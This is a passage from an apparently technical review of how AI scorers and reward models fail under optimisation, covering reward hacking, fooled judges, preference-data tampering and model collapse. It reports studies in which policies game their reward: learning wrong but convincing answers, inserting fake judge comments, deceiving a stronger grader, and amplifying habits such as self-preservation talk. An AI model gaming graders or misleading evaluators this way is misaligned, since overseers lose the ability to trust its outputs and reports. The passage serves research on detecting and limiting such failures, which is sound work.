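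The benchmarks could reveal some systematic errors. If the model had learned to treat popular misconceptions as true, it would have scored low on TruthfulQA, so its good result there is evidence against that. The mathematics problems could also reveal a habit of accepting wrong answers. The Alpaca test labels were majority votes among four people, so they could show where the model disagrees with people but not which flaws both overlook. A reward model from Claude 4 Opus graded the assistants, and a closely related model may overlook some of the same flaws they do.

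Average accuracy can also hide errors concentrated in one kind of response. If two scorers are both right 90% of the time, one may make scattered mistakes while the other misjudges every response with a particular flaw that occurs in 10% of cases. Measuring accuracy on each kind of flaw would distinguish them, but it requires external labels for those flaws.

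## When a policy is optimised against the scorer

On a fixed test set, a flaw that appears in 1% of responses can lower a scorer's accuracy by at most one percentage point. The same flaw matters far more when a policy's reward depends on the scorer's approval, because training then makes wrongly accepted responses more common. Researchers call this reward hacking, a harmful kind of response shift in which the policy moves towards the responses that the scorer judges least accurately. If developers later train the scorer on the policy's new responses, the scorer's errors can also affect its next training set.

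### How a rare error becomes common

Suppose a scorer mistakes a certain flaw for a strength and gives responses with that flaw 1 point more than others. A common training objective is the average score minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original policy. The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. With β = 0.2, flawed responses gain a factor of e⁵, or about 148, over the others. If 1% of responses had the flaw at first, their share becomes

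148 / (148 + 99) = 60%.

A scorer that only accepts or rejects gives correct responses and accepted errors the same reward, so the best policy would keep the original ratio between them. Training can still change the ratio, because all responses depend on the same weights. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when this happens. Let p be the share of responses that the scorer accepts, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Let s_E, s_C and s_R be the gradients of the log-probabilities of accepted errors, correct responses and rejected responses. If the scorer accepts every correct response, the log of the ratio of accepted errors to correct responses grows at the rate

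p(1 − p) · [(s_E − s_C) · (s_C − s_R) + q · |s_E − s_C|²].

The product of the two differences is positive if the changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones also favor accepted errors over correct ones. The term with q is never negative and grows as errors become more common, so errors can speed up their own growth. In a small simulation, training made correct responses more common when 10% of accepted responses were initially wrong. When 30% were initially wrong, correct responses became more common at first and then rarer, and with 50%, correct responses became rarer from the start.

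Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules. The scorer checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that was right about those two and wrong about the rest. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the scorer accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. When training also used true labels for a quarter of the accepted responses, 95.2% were correct.

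The record of prompts, responses and verdicts would have looked the same if all the accepted responses had been correct. Moya and colleagues therefore conclude that no monitor can tell from that record alone whether the scorer has accepted incorrect responses.

Some scorer errors do less damage than this. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a dispute over how sensitive training is to errors in the scorer. Plesner and colleagues found that noise in up to 20% of verdicts left performance within one point of training without noise, but Egashira and colleagues found that systematic errors could delay progress, stall it or make performance collapse. Both findings make sense if random errors largely cancel out over many samples, while a policy can learn to trigger a systematic error every time.

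### Self-play with a hidden audit

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured how far a judge's approval of answers can diverge from their correctness. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, then judged its own answers without an answer key. Zhou turned off the model's usual thinking step and required a short, fixed answer format, which kept accuracy low and left many wrong answers to exploit.

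Training had two rounds. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and scored every answer from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 or more counted as acceptance. DPO then trained the model to prefer accepted answers over rejected answers to the same question.

To check the results, Zhou compared the model's final answers on 1,319 test questions with the dataset's official solutions, which neither the judge nor the training procedure used. The judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

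The model had learned to write wrong answers that looked right. When Zhou held the original judge fixed and tested it on 128 questions, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 89%, although the number of wrong answers barely changed. The accepted wrong answers were shorter than before and neatly structured, but their arithmetic was wrong.

A control run used the same data and training method but rewarded answers that matched the official solution. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy changed by less than 1 point. The inflation was therefore caused by the judge's reward, not by DPO itself.

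The effect does not appear in every run. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model as policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. Accuracy hardly changed in any of the five.

### Why the gap is small when the policy is usually right

The judge-truth gap is the judge's pass rate minus the policy's true accuracy. Let a be the accuracy, f the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts) and m the false-negative rate (the share of correct answers that it rejects). The judge passes a share 1 − m of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones, so

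gap = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f − a = (1 − a)f − am.

Before training, a was 0.209, f was 0.651 and m was about 0.036. The formula gives 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507, which matches the measured difference between 71.6% and 20.9%. Since f is at most 1, the gap is at most 1 − a. A policy that is right 90% of the time therefore has a gap of at most 10 points, even if the judge accepts every wrong answer.

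The table shows Zhou's results in four settings. The limit assumes that accuracy does not fall during training.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Limit on the gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
| 8B, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93.0% |
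| 4B, reasoning allowed | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54.0% |
| 4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | Not reported |

Zhou calls the limit falsifiable, but it follows from the definitions. The experiments show how close training brings the gap to that limit. They also show that a small gap does not prove that a judge is good. With reasoning allowed, the judge still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and the gap was small mainly because few answers were wrong. The same judge could do much more damage on harder problems.

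### Why judges from other families make the same mistakes

If the wrong answers exploited a quirk of one model, a judge from another developer should reject them. Zhou had other judges score the same answers and also formed a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that accepted an answer only if all three judges did. The table gives the share of wrong answers accepted in one of the three runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
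|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own model | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Unanimous panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 43.8% | 55.2% |

This run was the most favorable to the panel. Across all three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers after training.

A panel works best when its members make different mistakes. Suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts a plausible wrong answer with probability 0.9 and any other wrong answer with probability 0.1. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers. If their mistakes were independent, all three would accept 0.5³, or 12.5%. Instead, all three accept (0.9³ + 0.1³)/2, or 36.5%, because they all tend to accept the plausible ones. If the policy learns to make every wrong answer plausible, all three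 judges would accept 72.9%.

The table shows both effects. Before training, independent judges with these acceptance rates would have agreed on 24% of wrong answers, compared with the actual 43.8%. After training, the figures were 47% and 55.2%. Shared mistakes weakened the panel from the start, but by the end each judge accepted so many wrong answers that the panel would have been unreliable even if the judges' mistakes had been independent.

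Using the panel as the reward raised the share of wrong answers it accepted on the 128-question subset from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the training, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou found that the judge did much better when it had to commit to its own answer. It still saw the policy's answer, but it first had to write "My answer:" and a solution, and the procedure accepted the policy's answer only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, compared with 71.9% for a prompt that told the judge to solve the problem itself and to reject answers when uncertain, but did not require a written answer first.

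An independent solver can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its error rate on those problems, which was about 7%. Under the prompt without a required answer, the judge's false-positive rate was ten times higher, so the policy's answer must have influenced its verdict.

Commit-first judging changed the order of the steps, but it also replaced a score with an exact match, which prevents the judge from solving the problem correctly and then accepting a different answer. Some of the improvement may come from this stricter rule rather than from the new order.

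Zhou also trained a policy with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. In three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The reward therefore prevented hacking, but the policy's accuracy at mathematics stayed about the same.

The method works only if the judge can solve the task. The Qwen3-4B judge solved 93% of the GSM8K problems, so its answers were almost as good as an answer key. The same model as policy, with its reasoning suppressed, solved about 20%. Zhou also had judges choose the best of 16 programs for programming problems, without training the policy. Committing first reduced the judge-truth gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge but increased it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

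Essays and advice have no single final answer to match, so commit-first judging would need another form for them, such as having the judge write criteria before reading the response. Zhou's policies also had at most 14 billion parameters, and the study did not retrain a scorer on its own rationales. The standard judge's output format puts the score before the explanation, so its verdicts may not have depended on a written rationale.

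Earlier scores can also influence a scorer. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) added a random low score from a supposed earlier attempt to the judge's prompt. Seven of eight models then gave lower scores on average. In a follow-up test, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to ignore the earlier score reduced the effect.

### When the scorer writes a rationale

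Writing a longer evaluation does not protect a scorer from reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy based on Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve hard mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with fixed weights. The reward kept rising after accuracy had peaked and begun to fall. Among other tricks, the policy learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's own.

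The judge's written evaluations became more superficial and shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Since its weights had not changed, the new responses must have caused this. The same could happen to a scorer trained on its own rationales.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing self-written and reference rationales when a policy is optimised against the scorer. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. They trained some smaller judges to imitate its reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning to match its scores. They trained other judges with reinforcement learning alone, so those judges learned from rationales they had generated themselves.

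On a fixed test set, 4-billion-parameter judges that had imitated gpt-oss-120b had an agreement score of 85.9 out of 100, almost the same as the 85.1 for the other kind of judge. Policies trained with the other kind received high rewards from their judge but poor scores from gpt-oss-120b. When the judge had imitated gpt-oss-120b, the policies eventually scored well with both.

However, Liu and colleagues found that the most successful of these policies had learned to deceive gpt-oss-120b instead of writing better responses. The same outputs also fooled GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark. The comparison therefore does not show that imitating a stronger model's reasoning prevents reward hacking. The imitation may have taught the small judges to make the same mistakes as the large model, so that a policy could fool both in the same way. A check against known answers, like Zhou's, would avoid this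 problem, but these tasks have no known answers.

### When the policy's responses become training data

A policy can also influence the scorer through the preference data. In RLHF, people or AI judges often compare responses written by the policy itself, and their labels record which response they preferred but not why. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) studied what happens if an unwanted habit tends to appear in the policy's better responses.

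They deliberately trained a 7-billion-parameter model to have this problem. When a prompt contained the words "can you", about half of the model's responses were helpful and repeatedly mentioned "AI", and the rest were poor and did not mention it. GPT-4.1 then ranked four responses to each prompt, and the best and worst became a preference pair. Only the preferred response mentioned "AI" in 41% of pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.12%. This imbalance did not come from GPT-4.1 favouring the word itself, since it ranked the response without "AI" higher in 79% of cases where two responses were otherwise similar.

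The reward model trained on these pairs gave the version with the keyword "AI" the higher score in 77% of similar pairs. Training the policy with this reward model raised the share of its responses that used the keyword from 19% to 100%. Choosing the best of 16 responses, without further training the policy, raised the share from 20% to 60%. The method also amplified nine other habits, including promoting brands, spreading sexist propaganda and expressing a wish for self-preservation.

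Even a small share of such pairs may be enough. Hahm and colleagues mixed them into an ordinary preference dataset, and once the pairs made up 5% of the data, the keyword became more common in the selected responses, by about as much as with the original dataset.

Under the Bradley-Terry loss, pairs whose two responses use the keyword equally often provide no direct evidence about it. Suppose the keyword appears only in the preferred response in 5% of pairs, and in another 1% it appears in only one response, which is preferred half the time. Among the pairs that differ, the response with the keyword is preferred 5.5 times out of 6, or 92% of the time. If nothing else distinguished the responses, the reward model would give the keyword a bonus of log(5.5/0.5), or 2.4 points, even though 94% of pairs provide no direct evidence about it.

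An unbiased scorer does not fully solve the problem. Four outside reward models gave higher scores to responses without the keyword when the content was similar. Using these models to choose the best of several responses still made the keyword more common, because the policy's better responses contained it. When Hahm and colleagues trained a policy whose responses were about equally good with and without the keyword, choosing the best response no longer made the keyword more common.

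Hahm and colleagues also retrained the reward model on new responses from the trained policy. The keyword still spread quickly in the second and third rounds, and retraining largely stopped it only in the fifth. By then, most new pairs had the keyword in both responses, which diluted the evidence in its favor. But the policy's quality also improved more slowly. These experiments show what can happen when a habit is correlated with quality, but not how often that occurs in ordinary training. The researchers created the correlation on purpose, and their reward models did not write rationales.

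In theory, repeatedly retraining a reward model on a policy's responses can also reinforce the reward model's errors. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse how this can happen when the policy exploits those errors without considering how its responses will change the reward model. In small simulations, the errors were most likely to be reinforced when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. A larger reward model did better, so correct labels on new responses can help if the scorer can learn from them.

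### Training the scorer and the policy together

Some developers keep updating the scorer during training as the policy's responses change. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this as a useful remedy for response shift, but warns that the scorer and policy can settle on the same shortcuts if nothing outside the loop corrects them.

The risk is especially clear when the policy and the scorer share weights, because the reward can then rise simply because the scorer has become more lenient. With a separate, fixed scorer, it can rise only if the policy's responses change. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports that a model trained with shared weights and no safeguards lost about 19 points on a test of instruction following within 400 steps and ended well below where it started. The paper describes a failure in which the scorer approves almost every response, an extreme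 version of the errors that spread in the majority-vote model.

A similar collapse can happen late in training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on its own evaluations first became more accurate, then much less accurate while its reward continued to rise. Including true answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

Even a scorer with correct labels can create a bad incentive for the policy. *V1* (2026) trains one model to both write solutions and verify them. If the model also earns a reward for spotting wrong solutions, it may start writing empty or obviously wrong ones because they are easy to reject. *V1* avoids this by training the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct solution.

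Training the scorer alongside the policy can also work. *Cooper* (2025) reports that this reduced reward hacking, although the updates to its reward model relied on an outside language model. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) alternates between training a model to verify mathematical proofs and using it to train a proof writer. The training process also checks whether the mistakes the verifier reports are real, so it evaluates the rationale as well as the verdict.

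Kenton and colleagues kept the judge fixed and trained a critic together with the policy. One model served as both policy and critic, and the critic received more reward when the judge rejected the policy's solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward came from true answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, and the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer. Critics that did not train with the policy did not provide this benefit.

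In early experiments, the critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing at great length, and it won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited its critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which kept training stable but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors.

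## Data mixtures and outside checks that limit the errors

Small amounts of outside information prevented some of these failures. True answers for 1% of the prompts stopped the collapse in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. Moya and colleagues used true labels for a quarter of the accepted responses. These proportions are hard to compare because developers mix four different things, and each mixture limits a different error.

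| Mixture | Error it can reduce | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Self-written and reference rationales | Rationale shift, and reasons the scorer would not find alone | Wrong labels, and false claims that still lead to the right verdict |
| Self-labels and external labels | Systematically wrong verdicts on the kinds of comparison that have external labels | Wrong verdicts on all other kinds, and wrong reasons |
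| New and old data | Response shift, and loss of accuracy on earlier responses | Any bias that the labels share in every round |
| Ordinary and deliberately flawed responses | Flaws that are too rare in ordinary data | Flaws that nobody thought to plant |

A developer can change one of these without changing the others. In Li and colleagues' version of DAgger, for example, the mix of student and teacher turns changed over time, but every label came from the teacher.

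### Self-written and reference rationales

*MuseCritic* (2026) repeats the main ablation by Ankner and colleagues in another field, music. Its scorer writes a critique of a song, and a reward head then rates the song on five dimensions. With the same songs, reward head and training settings, training the head on the scorer's own critiques led to better predictions of the ratings than training it on critiques by Gemini. Removing critiques raised the mean squared error from 0.23 to 0.50. The paper suggests that the two models' critiques differ in vocabulary and amount of information, so the result is further evidence that rationale shift hurts a reward head.

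As in Ankner and colleagues' system, reference critiques are used only to teach the model to write critiques. Neither study tests a scoring head trained on both reference and self-generated critiques.

*EnGRICH* tests what a limited supply of human critiques can add to a generative reward model. Directly imitating 12,000 human critiques worked poorly. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks fell from 62.9% to 61.4% for Qwen3-4B and rose from 63.1% to 65.2% for Gemma 3 12B. Reinforcement learning on 60,000 preference labels reached 65.9% and 67.4%, respectively, but used five times as many comparisons.

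The paper's own method uses the human critiques to train a checker, which lists the points a good critique should cover and rates the scorer's self-written critiques against them. One experiment kept the same 60,000 labels while raising the number of comparisons with human critiques from 0 to 3,000, then 6,000, then 12,000. Accuracy and critique quality both improved as that number grew.

Most of the benefit came from comparisons without a human critique. Gemma averaged 67.4% when the checker guided training only on the 12,000 comparisons with human critiques, the same as with labels alone, and 70.3% when it guided training on all 60,000. In this experiment, human critiques were more useful as a standard for judging the scorer's own critiques than as text to imitate. The scorer can still learn any error that the checker accepts.

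### Labels built into the comparisons

Developers can also avoid human labels by constructing pairs in which they know the better response in advance. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, do this by answering an altered question:

1. A language model, Mixtral 8x22B, answers a user's question. This becomes the preferred response.
2. The same model writes a similar but different question and answers that one well. As an answer to the original question it should be worse, so it becomes the rejected response.
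3. A judge compares the two responses 15 times, writing a rationale each time. One judgement that picks the preferred response, chosen at random, enters the training data. If all 15 are wrong, the pair drops out.
4. Training starts again from the original Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and the resulting scorer writes the judgements for the next round.

Mixtral generated the judgements for the first round, and the scorer generated its own in later rounds. The 20,582 reasoning questions came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench and some of its categories, and agreement with people on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark.

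| | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, overall | 75.4 | 83.9 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 87.7 | 88.3 |
| Difficult chat | 58.9 | 69.0 | 75.4 | 79.1 | 80.3 | 84.2 |
| Safety | 69.2 | 85.7 | 89.5 | 89.7 | 90.5 | 91.5 |
| Reasoning | 78.5 | 82.6 | 81.7 | 83.9 | 82.2 | 81.0 |
| MT-Bench | 77.8 | 79.0 | 78.7 | 78.9 | 77.5 | 78.9 |

The same procedure with human labels from HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, reached 87.0 on RewardBench after four rounds, so the constructed labels worked at least as well as human ones on this benchmark.

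The reasoning score fell from 83.9 in round 3 to 81.0 in round 5, a decline the overall score doesn't show, even though all the training questions were about reasoning. Some of this may be noise, since the reasoning score had moved up and down before. Agreement with people on MT-Bench hardly changed, but there may have been little room for improvement, as GPT-4 reached only 79.1.

The way the pairs were built could also explain the pattern. The rejected response answers a different question, so a scorer can often reject it as irrelevant without checking its steps. This method seldom deliberately introduces calculation errors into relevant answers.

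A training example printed in the paper shows another weakness. The user asks for the percentage difference between 16,200 and 12,000, and both responses do the same calculation and get 35%. The rationale lists no mistake in either response. Its reason for choosing response A is that "percentage difference" is a more precise term than response B's "percentage calculation". The built-in label also favored A, so the filter kept the rationale even though its reason was a quibble.

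Balanced data did not remove position bias either. Wang and colleagues put the better response first in half of the training examples, but the final scorer was right 91.1% of the time when the better response came second and 85.5% when it came first. Restarting from the original model prevents damage to the weights from carrying over, but the next scorer can still pick up habits from the judgements it is trained to imitate. The paper has no experiment that isolates the effect of restarting.

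In another comparison using the same Mixtral responses, a first round of training on Mixtral's judgements gave a RewardBench score of 83.9, while a first round on Llama's own judgements gave 80.0. Much of the gap came from the safety category, where the scores were 85.7 and 72.8. Mahan and colleagues' runs that started from GPT-4 and Llama 70B rationales also went in opposite directions, so neither self-written nor borrowed rationales are reliably the better starting point for a generative reward model.

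### Ratios of synthetic to human-labelled data

Wang and colleagues also trained scorers for one round on mixtures of their constructed comparisons and HelpSteer2. The table gives the RewardBench results, ordered from all synthetic to all human-labelled.

| Synthetic : human-labelled | Overall | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 83.5 | 70.6 | 84.2 | 81.6 |
| 5:1 | 85.8 | 72.6 | 88.0 | 85.3 |
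| 2:1 | 83.3 | 68.9 | 84.7 | 82.3 |
| 1:1 | 84.2 | 68.1 | 88.1 | 83.6 |
| 1:2 | 85.8 | 71.1 | 89.1 | 85.7 |
| 1:5 | 84.7 | 68.1 | 88.9 | 84.4 |
| 0:1 | 85.6 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |

There is no clear best ratio. Two of the lowest-scoring ratios fall between the two highest-scoring ones, 5:1 and 1:2. If the ratio had a strong effect, neighbouring ratios should score more alike. The best mixtures beat human labels alone by only 0.2 points, which is less than the standard error of about 0.65 for 2,985 pairs.

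Other differences could easily outweigh the ratio. The synthetic data for this table, which the paper says Llama generated, scored 83.5 on its own, but Llama's data scored 81.4 in the comparison of judges. The choice of checkpoint or another detail may matter about as much as the whole range of ratios. Changing the ratio also changed the mix of prompts, because the synthetic pairs were all reasoning questions, while HelpSteer2 is more general.

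### How many true labels a blind spot needs

Self-labels are riskier than labels built into the pairs, because they come from the scorer's own verdicts. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024) starts with human labels and then adds self-labels, keeping only those on which the model is confident. *PerSPL* (2026) keeps the human labels in every round. From the second round on, apart from a regularisation term, its loss is

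α · (loss on human labels) + (1 − α) · (loss on self-labels).

It also calibrates the model's confidence using only human-labelled comparisons, and starts each round from a new, randomly initialised model. Calibration can reveal overconfidence if the human-labelled data include cases where the model is overconfident. A confidence threshold alone does not help with a blind spot, because the scorer may be confidently wrong there.

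The majority-vote model can show how true labels change the outcome. Let a be the share of true labels among inputs of one kind, and let the majority of nine verdicts label the rest. If the scorer is right with probability p on this kind, and f(p) is the chance that the majority is right, the next round's accuracy is

p_next = a + (1 − a) · f(p).

The table follows a kind of input that the scorer judges correctly 40% of the time at first.

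| Share of true labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40.0% | 34.0% | 24.0% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 10.1% | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| 20% | 40.0% | 41.3% | 43.6% | 47.6% | 55.4% | 70.4% | 92.5% | 99.98% |

With 10% true labels, accuracy falls until almost the only correct labels left are the true ones. With 20%, it rises slowly to one half, and after that the vote speeds up the improvement. The threshold from this starting point is about 18%. Weaker starting points need a larger share of true labels, and an input that starts at 35% still falls to about 23% when 20% of the labels are true. It takes a share a little above 22% to raise accuracy from every starting point.

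These figures are an illustration, not a recommended ratio. A real scorer may generalise from fewer examples, which could be why 1% was enough in one experiment. The figures also hold only if the true labels cover the blind spot. If the scorer never penalises missing units and no human-labelled comparison depends on them, *a* is zero for that kind of input, however many human labels the dataset contains.

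Coverage also affects how many labels are needed. Suppose the blind spot makes up 300 of 1,000 comparisons. Labelling 20% of all comparisons takes 200 labels, of which about 60 fall in the blind spot. A developer who knew where the blind spot was could get the same effect by labelling only those 60.

### Keeping old comparisons and adding new ones

When a policy changes, a scorer needs labels for the new responses, and developers must decide what to do with the old labels. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this choice over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts, a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled the answers in place of human annotators, and a much smaller reward model was trained on its labels.

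One experiment compared three choices of training data for the reward model: only the newest comparisons, a sample of the same size from all rounds, and everything collected so far. Using everything worked best. The mixed sample did only slightly better than the newest data alone, so most of the advantage seems to come from having more data. All three methods avoided the collapse that followed when the policy trained for a long time against the first round's reward model. After four rounds, the policy still exploited the reward model to some extent with all three methods.

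Policies did best when they restarted from the original version in each round. Those that continued from the previous round's policy often failed to recover from earlier exploitation, even with a retrained reward model.

These reward models wrote no rationales. When a scorer does write them, its old rationales go out of date as it changes, but correct labels on old pairs stay correct. A developer should therefore keep the labelled pairs and sample new rationales for them, much as Qiu and colleagues collected new histories for their retriever in every round.

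### What carries over from research on model collapse

The loss of quality when generative models train repeatedly on their own output has its own literature, under the name model collapse. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, show that much depends on whether new data replace the old or join them. In a sequence of linear models, each fitted to labels from earlier ones, the test error after n rounds is

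C · n with replacement, and C · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) with accumulation,

where C is the first model's error. The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, the error is 10C with replacement and 1.55C with accumulation. Small language models trained on children's stories behaved similarly. Their loss rose over the rounds when synthetic text replaced the original stories, and stayed level or fell when it was added to them.

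The proof relies on each round adding fresh, independent noise, which partly averages out. A scorer's blind spot is a bias that every round shares. Suppose each round of self-labelling adds the same bias b, such as a slight extra preference for long answers. With replacement, the bias after n rounds is (n − 1)b. With accumulation, the newest batch makes up 1/n of the data and adds b/n, so the total is

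b · (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

After 100 rounds, the shared bias is about 4.2b with accumulation, instead of 99b without it. Accumulation greatly slows the growth of the bias, but the bias still has no upper limit.

*Position* (2025), a paper on what model collapse means, points out that the share of real data falls towards zero when only synthetic data accumulate. Adding fresh real data limits the error. In the bias example, if a share s of every new batch has true labels, the bias settles at b(1 − s)/s, which is 4b when s is 20% and b when s is 50%.

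Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, prove a sharp condition for a model that estimates the mean and covariance of a normal distribution. Each round adds a batch of real and generated samples to the existing data, and the model treats them all alike. Its estimates converge to the true values exactly when

Σₜ (real share of batch t) · (batch t's share of all data so far) = ∞.

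With batches of equal size, the second factor shrinks roughly like 1/t, and any fixed positive share of real data satisfies the condition. But convergence is slow once generated samples make up more than half of each batch. With 10% real data, the squared error of the estimated mean shrinks roughly like t^(−0.2), so halving it takes 32 times as many rounds.

In the majority-vote model, a small share of true labels may never be enough to correct the scorer. Generated samples in the normal-distribution model reproduce the current estimate, so even a small share of real data eventually corrects it. Majority voting, however, moves the labels further from the truth wherever the scorer is usually wrong, so the share of true labels has to exceed a threshold. Self-labelled scorers resemble the majority-vote model more closely.

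Other studies calculate the best weight for real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) finds it to be about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, when the amounts of real and synthetic data are equal. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) gets the same number for one kind of linear regression and at least one half for another. Scorer developers usually know where each label came from, so they could apply such weights. But the numbers depend on the statistical model, and there is no reason to expect them to hold for shared blind spots.

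Adding more synthetic data does not replace fresh information. In the setting of *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026), models trained only on synthetic data can come arbitrarily close to the first model's performance but cannot exceed it.

Average error can also hide a loss of detail. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' image models kept the main kinds of variation among faces when data accumulated, but seemed to stop generating details such as glasses. A scorer might similarly lose the ability to notice a rare flaw while its average accuracy stays about the same.

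### Filtering by an imperfect verifier

Filters bring in outside information without adding human-written text. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse a verifier that accepts a synthetic example if it is close enough to the verifier's own estimate. In their linear model, training on the accepted examples first improves the fit by removing random error. Over many rounds, the model converges to the verifier's estimate, including its bias.

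Suppose the correct value of a parameter is 0, the verifier's estimate is 1, and the model starts at −0.5. If each round halves the distance to the verifier's estimate, the model moves to 0.25, then 0.63, then 0.81. The error falls from 0.5 to 0.25 in the first round, but rises to 0.63 in the second, which is larger than at the start. A developer who tested only one round would conclude that the filter works.

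Yi and colleagues found the same dependence on the verifier in experiments. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then for 40 rounds on the best of its own images, chosen by a verifier. It scored 21.2 on a measure of image quality where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. However, the verifier had been trained on those 60,000 images. With verifiers trained on less data, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

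*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites evidence that a verified subset can sometimes be more useful than a full human-written dataset, so filtering with a good verifier is a serious alternative to collecting more data. When a scorer is trained only on its rationales that reach the right verdict, the preference label serves as the verifier. Repeated filtering should bring the scorer's verdicts closer to the labels, but it may not improve the reasoning behind them.

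### Deliberately flawed responses

Planting a flaw in a response gives a developer both a label and its reason. A model can plant flaws cheaply, but they may not resemble real ones. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, compared three ways of producing critiques to train Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. The model could

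- critique a solution directly,
- critique it with a correct reference solution at hand,
- plant a bug in a correct solution and then critique the result.

Tang and colleagues measured how often the critic's corrected solution was right. The untrained model scored 53.0%. With up to 170,000 training examples, accuracy levelled off at about 55.1% for direct critiques and reached 58.3% for critiques written with a reference solution. Training on planted bugs lowered the score to 49.0%. Most of these bugs were simple arithmetic slips or confused variables, repeated many times, so the critic had little chance to learn subtler mistakes.

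The method with reference solutions continued to improve over three rounds of self-training, but its filter removed many hard cases. The filter kept 91.8% of the critiques for grade-school problems and 27.1% of those for olympiad problems.

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports another failure with planted errors, this time in training models to correct their own reasoning. A fifth of the training examples contained one to four synthetic errors, based on mistakes the models actually made. The models were trained to recognise and fix each error but not to write it, and self-correction did not emerge.

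The balance between good and bad responses seems to matter less than how realistic the flaws are. With 10,000 examples of ordinary model-written solutions, Tang and colleagues' critic scored 56.8% when half of the solutions were wrong, 56.6% when three quarters were, and 55.1% when one quarter were. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) trained models on critiques of student answers and also got its best average, 39.9%, when half of the answers were correct. The average was 38.6% with only correct answers and 36.8% with only incorrect ones. The paper concludes only that both extremes are worse, not that an even split is optimal in general.

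People can plant subtler flaws. To train CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that finds bugs in code, contractors edited bugs into model-written answers, as *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes. They had to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. If the critic catches a bug with probability c, the bug passes this check with probability

1 − c³.

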